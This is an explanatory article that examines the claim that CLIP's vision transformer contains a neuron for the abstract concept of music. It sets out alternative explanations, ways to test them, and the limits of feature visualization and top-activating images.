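# Whether CLIP and similar models learn abstract concepts such as music, and how to test it

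## What CLIP is and what the claim about music says

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is a neural network that OpenAI published in 2021 and trained to match images with their captions. In *What Do Vision Transformers Learn?*, Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022) described a unit in the image-processing part of CLIP that responds strongly to photographs of boomboxes, speakers, a record player, audio recording equipment and a performer. Their feature visualization of the unit, an image optimised from noise to make the unit respond as strongly as possible, shows a disco ball. These objects look different, and the researchers concluded that the concept of music unites them.

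Ghiasi and colleagues claim that the CLIP unit responds to music, and that vision transformers trained without language lack such units. Music is a thematic concept, meaning that its members share a topic but are not all the same kind of thing. It can include a disco ball, for example, which the category concept "musical instrument" does not. They based the comparison on models trained to classify images, whose features they found to detect single objects or common backgrounds. In their introduction, however, they extend it to "vision-only models" in general, a wider group than the one they describe comparing. To explain the difference, they proposed that a model should need some higher-level organisation of what it recognises to handle captions well, because the possible captions for an image far outnumber the thousand classes of ImageNet, the standard labelled image collection. This is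 a conjecture about training, and we can check whether it is plausible by examining CLIP's loss function.

### Two encoders and one loss

CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder. Each turns its input into a vector, which a linear projection maps into a joint space (512 dimensions in the ViT-B/16 version). CLIP then rescales the vectors to length one, so the dot product of an image vector and a caption vector is the cosine of the angle between them. CLIP uses this cosine to measure how well the image and caption match.

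Radford, Kim and colleagues (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021) trained the original CLIP models on 400 million image–text pairs from the internet. They searched for pairs whose text contained one of 500,000 queries and kept up to 20,000 pairs per query. The base query list was every word that occurs at least 100 times in English Wikipedia, so it almost certainly included ordinary musical vocabulary. They first tried to predict the exact words of each caption, but this was slow, so they switched to the easier task of predicting which caption as a whole goes with which image.

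Take a batch of $N$ pairs. Let $u_i$ be the vector of image $i$, $v_j$ the vector of caption $j$, and $\tau$ the temperature, a positive number that training adjusts along with the weights. The score of a pairing is $s_{ij} = u_i \cdot v_j / \tau$, and the loss is

$$L = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_{j} e^{s_{ij}}} + \log\frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_{j} e^{s_{ji}}}\right]$$

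The first logarithm is the log-probability of the correct caption given image $i$, with all $N$ captions in the batch as candidates. The second is the log-probability of the correct image given caption $i$. Training lowers the loss by raising the cosine similarity of the $N$ matching pairs relative to that of the $N^2 - N$ mismatched pairs.

Three invented pairs show the arithmetic. Suppose that partway through training the cosines are these:

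| | "Dancing at the club" | "Dad's old turntable" | "Our dog at the beach" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photo of a disco ball | **0.30** | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| Photo of a record player | 0.21 | **0.32** | 0.08 |
| Photo of a dog | 0.09 | 0.07 | **0.29** |

The true pairs lie on the diagonal. Radford and colleagues started the temperature at 0.07. Dividing the first row by 0.07 and normalising gives the disco ball probabilities of 73% for its own caption, 23% for the turntable caption and 4% for the dog caption. Over all rows and columns the loss is about 0.21, against 1.10 for blind guessing among three. Lowering the temperature makes small differences in cosine matter more. The gap of 0.08 between the disco ball's two musical captions gives odds of about 3 to 1 at 0.07 and about 3,000 to 1 at 0.01, the lowest temperature Radford and colleagues allowed.

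The gradient of the loss pushes the image and caption in each false pairing apart in proportion to the sum of two current probabilities, that of the caption given the image and that of the image given the caption. In the example, this sum is 0.42 for the disco ball and the turntable caption and 0.10 for the disco ball and the dog caption, so the push is about four times as strong for the turntable caption. Within a small batch, the loss therefore works against grouping musical images together.

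CLIP's real training batches held 32,768 image-caption pairs, enough to make a feature for the topic of music useful. If one pair in a hundred had to do with music, a feature that only separated musical from non-musical material would cut the candidate captions for a musical image from 32,768 to about 330. With no other information, this would reduce the loss on that image from 10.4 to 5.8. Other features would be needed to pick out the right caption among the 330. The conjecture about captions holds up to this extent, but the loss doesn't depend on how the network stores the information. Separate features for instruments, stages and dance floors could narrow the candidates in the same way, as could a pattern spread over hundreds of neurons.

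Other groups soon built models of the same design. *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text* (2023) lists ALIGN, BASIC and OpenCLIP. OpenCLIP is an open reimplementation whose weights anyone can download. A result on one version may not hold for another, and agreement between versions can be weaker evidence than it seems. Widely used OpenCLIP models were trained on LAION-2B, a dataset of two billion image-text pairs that was filtered with one of OpenAI's CLIP models, so finding a music unit in both these models and OpenAI's CLIP does not count as finding it in two fully independent systems.

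### How an image becomes neuron activations

Radford and colleagues trained eight main versions of CLIP. Five use a convolutional network (a ResNet) as the image encoder, and three use a vision transformer, the architecture in which the music unit was found. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) had introduced the vision transformer shortly before. It applies the design that language models use for words to images, with as few changes as possible.

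ViT-B/16 cuts an image of 224 by 224 pixels into square patches 16 pixels wide, which makes 14 rows of 14, or 196 patches. A learned linear map turns the pixel values of each patch into a vector of 768 numbers. The model adds a learned code for the patch's position to each vector and puts one extra vector, the class token, at the front of the sequence. The final state of the class token represents the whole image, and CLIP projects it into the joint space.

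The 197 vectors then pass through 12 blocks. Each block has an attention step, in which the vectors exchange information, followed by a feed-forward step, which processes each vector separately. Each step adds its result to its input, so a running vector of 768 numbers per patch, usually called the stream, goes through the whole network.

The neurons in question sit inside the feed-forward step, which expands each vector from 768 numbers to 3,072 and then compresses it to 768 again. For a normalised input vector $x$, the $k$-th hidden value and the output of the step are

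$$h_k = \mathrm{GELU}(w_k \cdot x + b_k), \qquad \text{output} = \sum_{k=1}^{3072} h_k\, d_k + c$$

where GELU is a smooth function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and flattens negative ones to nearly zero. Each $h_k$ is the activation of one neuron. The weights $w_k$ fix which inputs raise it, and the vector $d_k$ fixes what it adds to the stream when it is active. With 3,072 neurons in each of 12 blocks, the image encoder of ViT-B/16 has 36,864 neurons of this sort.

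Feucht and Bau (2024), in *Neuron Interpretation*, define a neuron in a feed-forward network as a unit that takes in values from many other units and outputs a single number. They note that in a convolutional network, the word usually means a filter, which outputs a map over the whole image. A transformer neuron falls between the two because it outputs one number for each of the 197 vectors. Describing "the response of the music neuron to this photograph" therefore requires reducing 197 numbers to one, such as their sum, their maximum or the value at the class token, and different choices can rank the same photographs differently.

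A model can also carry information without having a neuron for it. When OpenAI announced its study of CLIP's neurons, it reported that CLIP could often tell that a photograph was taken in San Francisco, and sometimes in which neighbourhood, although the researchers searched for a San Francisco neuron and found none. They supposed that the information lay in a direction across many neurons or in some more complicated shape. This matters for the second half of the music claim, because failing to find a music neuron in a vision-only model does not establish that the model fails to represent music.

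### Two kinds of model without captions

A vision-only model is an image model trained without captions. The two kinds differ in how much human classification goes into them.

The older kind of model learns from class labels. Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained their vision transformers to predict the right label for each image, using either ImageNet (1.3 million images in 1,000 classes), its larger parent collection (14 million images in 21,000 classes) or a Google dataset of 303 million images in 18,000 classes. Such a model learns from human categories without seeing any sentences. Its loss does not reward grouping a disco ball with a record player, because the labels make them as different from each other as a disco ball and a dog.

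The newer kind learns from images alone, and the usual example is DINOv2, from the company Meta. Oquab, Darcet and colleagues (2023), in *DINOv2*, trained it with a pair of networks, a student and a teacher. Each network receives a different crop of one image and produces a probability distribution over a set of learned prototypes, $p_s$ for the student and $p_t$ for the teacher. The student's weights change so as to reduce

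$$L = -\sum p_t \log p_s$$

which is smallest when the student's distribution matches the teacher's. The teacher's weights are a moving average of the student's earlier weights. A second loss of the same form hides some patches from the student and compares the two networks' outputs at the hidden positions.

This training rewards whatever two crops of one picture have in common. A picture of a nightclub may well contain both a disco ball and a record player, and crops of that picture would link the two, even though the training never pairs separate photographs of them. So DINOv2 could learn to group things by theme because they appear together in pictures, without using any words.

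To train DINOv2, Oquab and colleagues started with 1.2 billion images crawled from the web and assembled a training set of 142 million by retrieving those similar to images in curated collections, including the large version of ImageNet. The pipeline used no text or labels, but people had built those collections around categories, so the categories influenced which images DINOv2 learned from. Its successor, *DINOv3* (2025), uses a larger dataset and model, also without manual annotation.

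Radford and colleagues valued language because it can express, and so supervise, a much wider range of visual concepts than a fixed list of classes. Oquab and colleagues answered that captions only approximate the content of an image, and that training on them limits what a model retains. Both can be right, since a caption such as "Dancing at the club" keeps the topic of the photograph but omits nearly everything visible in it. Losing that kind of detail would favour a music unit.

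### What "multimodal neuron" means

*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) applied the term "multimodal neuron" to CLIP. The term refers to a neuron in the image encoder that responds to a subject in photographs, in drawings and in pictures of written words. The paper's best-known example, the Spider-Man neuron, responds to the costumed hero, comic-book drawings of him, spiders, and an image of the word "spider", which reaches the neuron as pixels. No neuron in CLIP receives both images and text, because the image and text encoders are separate networks whose outputs meet only in the joint space.

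*Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers* later used the term differently, for neurons inside a language model that receives images through a single added linear layer. One of these neurons responds most to image regions containing water and raises the probability of words such as "swim" and "fishes". The image encoder is frozen and was trained without text, so the result concerns how the language model uses visual input and doesn't show what units the encoder has.

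The music unit is part of the debate that the 2021 study began. Ghiasi and colleagues illustrated it with photographs and a synthesised image, but with no pictures of the word "music" or of song titles, so their examples don't show whether it is multimodal in the 2021 study's sense.

Goh and his co-authors took the idea from neuroscience. Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005), in *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, worked with eight patients whose epilepsy did not respond to drugs. Surgeons had implanted electrodes in the patients' brains to locate the source of their seizures, and had placed them solely according to medical need. The researchers recorded from the hippocampus and neighbouring regions while the patients looked at pictures. In a first session, they showed about 94 pictures and identified those that evoked a response. In later sessions,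 they showed three to eight views of whatever each of those pictures showed, varying the pose, clothing and background.

They obtained 993 signals, 343 from single neurons and 650 from small clusters of neurons that the electrodes could not separate. Of these, 132 responded to at least one picture. To test for invariance, the researchers measured how well the strength of a response distinguished pictures of one subject from all the others, and compared the result with those for 99 random groupings of pictures. For 51 signals, the real grouping scored higher than every random one. One neuron fired for all seven photographs that showed the actress Jennifer Aniston alone. Another fired for photographs of Halle Berry, for a drawing of her, for Berry dressed as Catwoman (though not for other Catwomen) and for the letters of her name. Only eight of the 132 signals responded to both a person and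 the person's written name.

Quian Quiroga and colleagues did not claim that one neuron stands for one person. Eight of the 51 invariant signals responded to two different subjects. They added that half an hour with a patient covers only a tiny part of all possible pictures, so finding an effective picture in that time suggests that each neuron responds to other things as well. Later evidence supports this. According to *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition*, the Aniston neuron also responded to Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in the series *Friends*. *An extension of the localist representation theory* quotes a report of a neuron that fired for pictures of the television host Oprah Winfrey and for her written and spoken name, and more weakly for the actress Whoopi Goldberg. Sheridan Feucht finds the analogy with CLIP a little odd, which *Neuron Interpretation* marks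 as Feucht's own opinion, because CLIP has to map images to high-level features to succeed at its training task and because the Halle Berry neurons are themselves contentious. According to Feucht, Gabriel Kreiman, one of the 2005 co-authors, now doubts that line of work.

The music claim also goes beyond what the 2005 study tested. A photograph of Halle Berry, a drawing of her and her written name all refer to one person, whereas a boombox and a disco ball are different things that tend to come up in the same conversations. The responses to Kudrow and Goldberg are closer to this kind of association than the better-known responses to Aniston and Berry are. For a related reason, Goh and colleagues worried that the label "concept neurons" would tempt readers to overinterpret their findings. They preferred to think of a visual counterpart to the topic features of language models, which respond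 to words that tend to occur in similar contexts. On that reading, a music unit could exist and still reflect only which things people mention together.

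## What else could make one unit respond to guitars and disco balls

The statement that CLIP has a music neuron combines five claims, and evidence for one of them may leave the others untouched:

1. The unit responds to varied images that have to do with music.
2. It responds to little else.
3. Its response does not rest on a surface cue, meaning a visible property, such as a colour, texture or layout, that often goes with music without being part of it.
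4. The model uses the unit, so that suppressing it changes how well the model matches images with captions.
5. Training on captions is the reason the unit exists.

Ghiasi and colleagues show seven of the ten ImageNet images that most activate the unit, which is in layer 10. These mainly show that the unit responds to a variety of images. They are little evidence that it is selective for music, because a unit whose ten strongest responses are all to musical images may respond almost as strongly to thousands of images unrelated to music. Ghiasi and colleagues did not suppress the unit to see whether the model uses it. The classifiers they compared with CLIP were trained without captions, but also on different images, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of language.

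The label "music" is uncertain because the listed objects include no instruments, although ImageNet has classes for guitars, violins and pianos. "Sound equipment" would cover everything except the performer and the disco ball in the synthesised image.

### Category concepts and thematic concepts

Sound equipment is a category concept, whereas a concept of music that includes both the performer and the disco ball is thematic. Psychologists make the same distinction between taxonomic and thematic relations. According to *Co-activation of Taxonomic and Thematic Relations in Spoken Word Comprehension*, a mouse and a dog are taxonomically related because they share features, while a mouse and a piece of cheese are thematically related because they appear in the same events. *The role of action representations in thematic object relations* adds that thematically related objects play complementary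 roles in an event, as a golf club and a golf ball do. A record player and a mirrored ball also play complementary roles at a disco, where one supplies the sound and the other scatters the light.

Categories and thematic concepts need different controls. Members of a category tend to share visible parts. Guitars and violins both have strings, a neck and a narrow waist, so a unit could respond to both by detecting those parts. A record player and a disco ball have no such parts in common, which makes the reported unit interesting. But objects used at the same events are also found in the same places, so photographs of them can share dim rooms, coloured lights and crowds. The main concern with a thematic concept is therefore that the unit may be responding to the shared setting.

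When people choose which of two items goes better with a third, they tend to rely more on taxonomic relations for animals and more on thematic relations for tools. Someone sorting test images by whether they "go with music" may therefore judge a flute and a songbird by different standards. A tester should write down what counts as musical before showing the model anything.

### What "abstract" means for something people hear

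Ghiasi and colleagues describe the music unit as responding to a complex abstract concept. Researchers usually measure abstractness by asking people to rate words. In *Concreteness ratings for 40 thousand generally known English word lemmas*, Brysbaert, Warriner and Kuperman (2014) asked more than 4,000 people online to rate words from 1 (abstract) to 5 (concrete). The instructions described a concrete word as one whose meaning people can experience directly through their senses or actions, and is easiest to explain by pointing or demonstrating. An abstract word, such as "justice", needs other words to explain it.

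Music should be concrete by that description, since anyone can play some. The instructions mentioned hearing, but the raters gave it little weight. Their ratings correlated positively with how strongly people experience a word's meaning through sight (0.45) and touch (0.41), and negatively with how strongly they do so through hearing (−0.26). "Deafening" scored 1.41 and "noisy" 1.69, close to the abstract end. Connell and Lynott (2012) had already found a negative relation with hearing in older norms.

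Concreteness ratings for some musical words also differ between studies. Brysbaert and colleagues' raters gave "concert" 4.35 and "gig" 2.89, but the older norms reversed the order, with 252 for "concert" and 525 for "gig" on a scale from 100 to 700. Brysbaert and colleagues attribute the largest discrepancies of this sort to ambiguous words, and "concert" can also mean an agreement and "gig" a carriage. Löhr (2021), in *What Are Abstract Concepts?*, objects more generally that most ratings record intuitions about word forms, and a word form may stand for several concepts. *Beyond concreteness* points out that raters agree about words at the extremes, such as "banana" and "justice", and disagree sharply about words in the middle, such as "game". For "music" itself, Concepticon's entry *Concept music* gives a mean concreteness of 5.34. That figure must come from a longer scale than Brysbaert's.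 If it was a seven-point scale, which is common, the raters placed music towards the concrete end.

Music is abstract to an image model in the sense that it is invisible. The image encoder receives no sound, and every picture "of music" shows something else, such as a source of sound, a listener or a page of notation. Being invisible is different from being general. *Distributional Measures of Semantic Abstraction* distinguishes the concrete-to-abstract scale from the specific-to-general scale. "Musical instrument" is more general than "guitar", but both are visible, so a unit that responds to every instrument has generalised without responding to anything abstract on the concrete-to-abstract scale.

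Another definition comes from *What we mean when we say semantic* (Reilly, Shain and colleagues, 2024), a glossary on which 52 researchers sought to agree. It defines an abstract concept, in the contemporary sense, as one that people understand primarily on the basis of language, with help from emotion and introspection, and 95% of the group endorsed the entry. If music is abstract in this sense, it is almost true by definition that a model needs language, such as captions, to learn it. In a published dissent, Marina Bedny objected that infants grasp the concepts of cause and agent before they can speak. According to the entry, examples of an abstract concept also often look different from one another, but Asifa Majid replied that examples of a concrete concept can too, as male and female ducks do.

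A tester can avoid these disputes by replacing "abstract" with the condition that the musical images share no simple visible property, such as a colour, texture, part or background, that the non-musical images lack. The condition covers only simple properties, and the tester must list them, because any response of an image encoder depends on some function of the pixels. A condition that excluded every such function would be impossible to meet.

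### Rival explanations

The most obvious alternative explanation is a surface cue that the images share, and Ghiasi and colleagues found clear cases of units that depend on one. In a vision transformer trained on class labels, the image that most strongly activates one unit contains a wolf, but a map of the unit's activation across the patches shows that it responds only to the grass and snow around the animal. A unit in CLIP responds to pictures made of adjacent images with sharp boundaries between them. Ghiasi and colleagues suggested that it might detect caption phrases such as "before and after" or "step-by-step", but the sharp boundaries alone would explain its response to these pictures. Surface cues that might explain the music unit include stage lighting, dark backgrounds and round, shiny objects.

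The unit may also be responding partly to text in the photographs. CLIP neurons can respond to written words, as the Spider-Man neuron does. Boomboxes and speakers often carry a maker's name, and concert photographs may include posters.

Alternatively, the unit may pool separate object detectors. Suppose that the vector entering a feed-forward step carries three signals, $g$ for guitars, $r$ for record players and $d$ for disco balls, each running from 0 to 1. A neuron could combine them like this:

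$$h = \mathrm{GELU}(4g + 4r + 4d - 2)$$

The unit's activation is close to 0 when all three objects are absent, about 2 when any one is present and about 6 when two are, so it works as a soft "or". A record player and a disco ball would each activate it strongly, although nothing in the formula represents what they have in common. A theremin, an electronic instrument played without touch, would not activate it unless it also activated one of the three detectors.

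But a unit that represents music must also build its response from earlier signals, so finding object detectors among its inputs does not refute the claim. Ding, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers*, studied how a version of OpenCLIP recognises abstract words from icons, such as "angry" from a picture of a face and fire. They trained sparse networks to imitate each feed-forward step, then traced which of the learned features contributed to the model's choice of word. Features for colours and simple shapes dominated throughout, but features for objects, abstract ideas and written text gained a larger share in later layers. Three annotators then judged a sample of the strongest links between a concrete feature and an abstract word. Of the links on which a majority agreed, 74.6% showed a specific relation to the word, such as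 one thing standing for another within the same situation, compared with 22.9% of deliberately mismatched pairs. In these cases the model used features for concrete things to reach the abstract word. Icons make this easier than photographs would, because designers draw them to convey a word through familiar conventions.

Unlike a pool, which responds only to the objects on its list, a music unit should also respond to other musical things. Nobody knows the list in advance, so rare instruments make better tests than guitars because they are less likely to be on it.

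A polysemantic unit responds to two or more unrelated things. One that responded to both audio equipment and mirrored surfaces could produce a row of boomboxes and a synthesised disco ball, and an observer looking for a common theme would conclude that it was music. Ghiasi and colleagues thought this mixing was why their method failed on the attention layers, where the model encodes a lot of information in 768 numbers. They hypothesised that the 3,072 neurons of the feed-forward step keep concepts more separate. That is a reason to look at those neurons first, but any one of them could still respond to unrelated things.

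The last alternative explanation is a topic feature, which tracks what people mention together in captions. It is hard to distinguish from a thematic concept. *Neural underpinnings of thematic and taxonomic processing in indirect semantic priming* describes thematic relations as relations between things that occur together in events, and people tend to mention such things together too. The two differ only when what people mention together is not what occurs together. For instance, people may write about a singer's divorce alongside her records, although music is not part of divorce proceedings.

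Ding and colleagues tested a version of this explanation. For each abstract word, they compared how much each concrete concept contributed to the model's choice with how strongly the two words were associated in a large set of training captions. The average rank correlation was about 0.07, and almost none of the correlations for individual words remained significant after correction for multiple tests. They concluded that co-occurrence in captions does not adequately explain the model's internal organisation. This is evidence against the model directly copying word statistics, but a topic feature could arise less directly. For example, a photograph of a disco ball captioned "Dancing at the club" links the ball to nightclubs even though the caption doesn't mention a ball, so counting words within captions would not detect the link.

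### Six pictures that separate most of the rivals

Each of these explanations has several versions, and a prediction has to be based on a specific one. In the table below, the surface cue is bright highlights on a dark background. The object pool contains guitars, violins, speakers, record players and disco balls, and its detectors also respond to drawings. The polysemantic unit responds to photographs of guitars and to polished metal.

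The pictures must be just as precise. The guitar is wooden, stands against a white wall and has no maker's name. The violin is a black line drawing on white paper, the sheet music has no title or lyrics, and the word "music" is in plain black type. The politician speaks under spotlights on a dark stage without banners, and the silver lamp stands in front of a dark curtain.

| Explanation | Guitar | Violin drawing | Sheet music | Word "music" | Politician on stage | Silver lamp |
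|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Music | high | high | high | either | low | low |
| Surface cue | low | low | low | low | high | high |
| Reading text | low | low | low | high | low | low |
| Object pool | high | high | low | low | low | low |
| Polysemantic unit | high | low | low | low | low | high |
| Caption topic | high | high | high | high | some | low |

The guitar photograph rules out only two of the six explanations. The sheet music is more informative because it looks nothing like an instrument and contains no words, but it would lose that advantage if the pool included a detector for musical notation. The music explanation allows either a high or a low response to the written word, because a unit can respond to many kinds of musical scenes without responding to text. A high response is consistent with a music unit, but also with a unit that detects text.

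These pictures do little to distinguish a music feature from a caption-topic feature. A low response to the written word would be evidence against a topic feature, but a high one would fit both explanations. The other difference in the table is a moderate response to the politician, which a topic feature might give because captions often mention stages and bands together. Pictures of a parked tour bus and a child drumming on saucepans would distinguish the two explanations better. Captions often connect tour buses with bands, while a parent may describe the child as "helping in the kitchen". A topic feature should therefore respond more to the bus, and a unit for scenes in which somebody is making music should respond more to the child. But someone who defines the theme of music broadly enough to include touring would expect a high response to both, so experimenters have to define the theme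 before running the test.

Several of these explanations may also apply to the same unit. For example, it could respond to instruments in general, but more strongly when the background is dark. The guitar on the white wall would then produce a moderate response that matches no row of the table. One picture per prediction is too few to detect this, so a test needs many pictures of each kind, with musical and non-musical images matched to look alike in other respects.

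### When a response would count as a concept

If a unit passes all of these tests, whether we can say it represents the concept of music depends on what a concept is, and there is no agreed answer. Reilly and colleagues note that philosophers, linguists and psychologists use the word "concept" in different senses. They also cite the philosopher Edouard Machery, who argued that the term may damage psychological theory.

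The least demanding standard requires only that a unit respond to varied instances of a concept (invariance) and to little else (selectivity). Much of the research on neurons uses this standard in practice. Quian Quiroga and colleagues looked for signals that separated pictures of one person from all other pictures, and Ghiasi and colleagues inferred a concept from what the images that most strongly activated a unit had in common. Researchers can check this standard by recording responses. However, a unit could meet it even if later layers did not use its output. An observer could then read the concept from the model even though it played no part in what the model does.

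One of the philosopher Jerry Fodor's conditions for concepts is that they act as causes and effects in thought. In *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks*, Lovering and Pavlick (2022) turned several of his conditions into experiments on five image encoders, two of them from CLIP. They made pictures in 18 classes, each a combination of one of three layouts, one of three shapes and either a clean or a fuzzy outline. They counted an encoder as having a concept such as "horizontal" if a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the encoder's output, could recognise it. To test causal use, they removed the direction that best separated the concept from its alternatives. Classification accuracy should then have dropped to chance for the classes that depended on the concept and stayed the same for the others.

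The encoders passed the tests of whether predictions follow the right visible properties, whether a concept is the same across examples, and whether removing one concept leaves the others intact, but they did not clearly pass the causal test. Lovering and Pavlick treat the causal question as open, partly because their method removes only information that a linear classifier can find, and their results cover only the first direction removed. They also regard passing their tests as necessary but not sufficient for meeting Fodor's criteria. For the music unit, meeting the causal standard means that the model uses the unit, so an experiment can decide whether it does without first settling the philosophical question.

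A stricter standard also requires concepts to support inference and to combine. Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn gave the example of concluding that turtles are slower than Ferraris because turtles are slower than rabbits and rabbits are slower than Ferraris. The inference works only if "rabbits" stands for the same thing in both premises. Order also matters when concepts combine, since "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John" contain the same parts but mean different things. Lovering and Pavlick's classes don't test this, because a fuzzy horizontal oval is the same figure whichever property comes first. A musical equivalent would be to distinguish a picture of a singer photographing a drummer from one of a drummer photographing a singer. A music unit could respond equally to both pictures and still be working correctly.

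Fodor also held that a thinker can use a concept when nothing in view prompts it, as when someone thinks "if it were raining" on a dry day. CLIP's image encoder computes its activations only from the image it receives, so its music unit can't activate independently of that image. Tests of the unit can show what it responds to and whether the model uses it. Inference and combination depend on what the rest of the model does with the unit's output, so anyone who requires them of a concept has to test the whole model.

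## Finding a neuron or feature to test

The image encoder of ViT-B/16 has 36,864 feed-forward neurons, so a tester has to choose which to examine. For each neuron, the tester can look at the photographs in a collection that activate it most, or synthesise a feature visualization. Ghiasi and colleagues did both for the music unit.

### Synthesising an image for one neuron

Their method starts from random noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to raise one neuron's activation. A feed-forward neuron has a separate activation at each patch, so they maximised the sum

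$$S_i(x) = \sum_{p=1}^{196} h_{i,p}(x)$$

where $h_{i,p}(x)$ is the activation of neuron $i$ at patch $p$ of image $x$, measured after the GELU function.

Summing activations over patches favors patterns that fill the picture. An activation of 0.1 at all 196 patches adds up to 19.6, while an activation of 5 at two patches and zero elsewhere adds up to 10. Ranking these two images by their maximum activation would reverse their order. A tester looking for neurons that respond to small objects, such as a guitar in the corner of a room, should rank images by the maximum as well.

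Raising the sum without any constraint tends to produce fine-grained noise that excites the neuron but looks like nothing. Ghiasi and colleagues discouraged this with a smoothing penalty and random alterations:

$$x^* = \arg\max_x \sum_{k=1}^{8}\Big[S_i(a_k(x)) - \lambda\, \mathrm{TV}(a_k(x))\Big]$$

Total variation (TV) is the sum of the differences between neighbouring pixels, so penalising it favours smooth images. (The paper prints this term with a plus sign but describes it as a penalty.) Each alteration $a_k$ shifts the image by up to 32 pixels, changes its colours and adds noise that fades to zero by the end of the search. The search takes 400 steps and draws eight new alterations at each step, so it gains little from a pattern that works only in one exact position or colour.

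Synthesising one image takes up to 90 seconds on a single graphics card, so making one for each of the 36,864 neurons could take 38 days. A single run of the ImageNet validation images through a model takes less than 20 minutes and can record every neuron's activations. It makes sense to rank photographs for all the neurons first and then synthesise images only for the promising neurons.

Ghiasi and colleagues also tried the method on the attention step. In this step, the model compares each patch's "query" vector with the other patches' "key" vectors to determine how much of each patch's "value" vector to pass on. The synthetic images for single coordinates of these vectors were mostly high-frequency patterns, and the images from deep layers were the hardest to interpret.

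The crowding of concepts that Ghiasi and colleagues blamed may not be the only reason, at least for queries and keys. Attention uses them only through their dot products, so rotating both sets of vectors in the same way would change their coordinates but not the model's output. No single coordinate therefore has a special role. GELU, by contrast, acts on each hidden value of the feed-forward step separately, so replacing neurons with rotated mixtures of them would change what the model computes. Feed-forward neurons are therefore a reasonable place to start, though each one may not stand for something a person would recognise.

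### What the music and morbidity images show

The music unit is one of two thematic units that Ghiasi and colleagues illustrate from layer 10. The other unit's synthetic image resembles skulls beside tombstones, and the photographs that activate it most include bloody weapons, zombies and skeletons. They suggest that this unit responds to morbidity. They describe both sets of photographs as visually dissimilar but did not measure similarity.

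Ghiasi and colleagues don't mention a disco ball among the music unit's photographs, so a tester should check whether ordinary photographs of disco balls activate it. The caption gives only the unit's layer, so the tester would first have to find the unit again among the 3,072 feed-forward neurons of layer 10.

Ghiasi and colleagues do not say why they show seven of the ten top images for each neuron, or how many neurons they inspected. They do not count the neurons with a theme in CLIP or in the classifiers, and they had no control set. A suitable control would be the top images of randomly chosen neurons from both kinds of model, judged by people who did not know which model the images came from. Without such a control, readers cannot tell how often an observer would find a theme in any seven photographs.

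Luck alone is an unlikely explanation for the music unit. ImageNet's thousand classes include about 26 musical instruments and eight or so kinds of sound equipment, such as loudspeakers and cassette players, so about 3% of its images are musical. The probability that seven images drawn at random would all be musical is

$$0.03^7 \approx 2.2 \times 10^{-11}$$

or about 2 in 100 billion. This should be adjusted for the search, since the researchers could choose from many neurons and show only seven of ten images. The probability of at least seven musical images among ten random ones is about 2.4 in a billion. Across 36,864 neurons, the expected number of such accidents is still only about 0.0001. The same calculation is less reassuring for broad themes. If a theme covers 10% of images, the expected number is about 0.3, so a full search for several such themes could well turn up one by luck.

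A neuron responds to properties of the pixels, and images that share a property often share a subject, so its top-activating images are not a random sample. Suppose a neuron responds to dark discs, which include loudspeaker cones and records, and 80% of the ImageNet photographs with prominent discs are musical. The probability of seven musical images in a row would then be $0.8^7$, or 21%. The serious alternative explanation is therefore that the neuron responds to a cue correlated with music, and more top-activating images from the same collection would do little to rule that out.

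### How far to trust synthetic images

Synthetic images don't always solve this problem, even though they should contain only what drives the neuron, without the incidental content of a photograph. Ghiasi and colleagues would have misread one CLIP unit from its synthetic image alone, which shows a crowd of people. The top photographs indicate that the unit responds to repeated objects of any kind.

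Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that a synthetic image can be entirely unrelated to how a unit responds to photographs. They modified Inception-V1, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, by adding a small circuit. Let $F$ be the activation of a unit for feathers and $D$ that of a unit for doughnuts. Let $E$ be the output of a classifier that gives 1 for photographs and 0 for synthetic images, and let $k$ be a large constant. The circuit computes

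$$B = \mathrm{ReLU}(D - kE), \quad C = \mathrm{ReLU}(F - k(1-E)), \quad A = B + C$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. For a photograph, $B$ is zero and $A$ equals $F$, so the new unit responds to feathers. For a synthetic image, $C$ is zero and $A$ equals $D$, so the search for its preferred image produces a doughnut. Geirhos and colleagues used such circuits to scramble the synthetic images of the whole last layer, and accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. With a different trick, they made the synthetic images of all 512 units in one layer of another network nearly identical without changing its accuracy at all.

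Nobody has reason to think that OpenAI tampered with CLIP in this way, so how unmodified networks process synthetic images is more relevant. Geirhos and colleagues studied the units in the last layer of Inception-V1, each of which is known to represent one class. In each earlier layer, they compared the activations produced by a synthetic image with those produced by photographs of the same class. They scaled the results so that two photographs of the same class would score 1 and photographs of different classes would score 0. The synthetic images scored close to 0 through about the first two thirds of the network and rose only in the last third.

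Some of that difference is harmless, since a synthetic image can have odd colours and textures and still show the right object. Geirhos and colleagues accept this for early layers but argue that layers responding to object parts should process synthetic images and photographs similarly. They tested the last layer of a convolutional network, so the result may not apply to layer 10 of a vision transformer. A tester can run a similar check on the music unit by comparing how the disco-ball image and the top photographs activate layers 1 to 9. The scale for judging similarity would be less certain, because nobody knows which photographs the unit should respond to.

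Geirhos and colleagues also proved a limit on what extreme images can reveal. Suppose someone knows which images produce a unit's highest activation $f_{\max}$ and its lowest activation $f_{\min}$, and wants to predict its activation for a new image. Guessing the midpoint is never wrong by more than

$$\frac{f_{\max} - f_{\min}}{2}$$

and for neural networks in general, no other way of using the two images can guarantee a smaller error. They cannot even guarantee a correct answer about whether the new activation is closer to the highest or the lowest. The reason is that, for any unit, another possible unit has the same two extremes and behaves quite differently in between. This is a worst-case result, and it leaves open how often trained networks contain such misleading units. It applies to extreme photographs as well as synthetic images, so a list of top-activating images has the same weakness.

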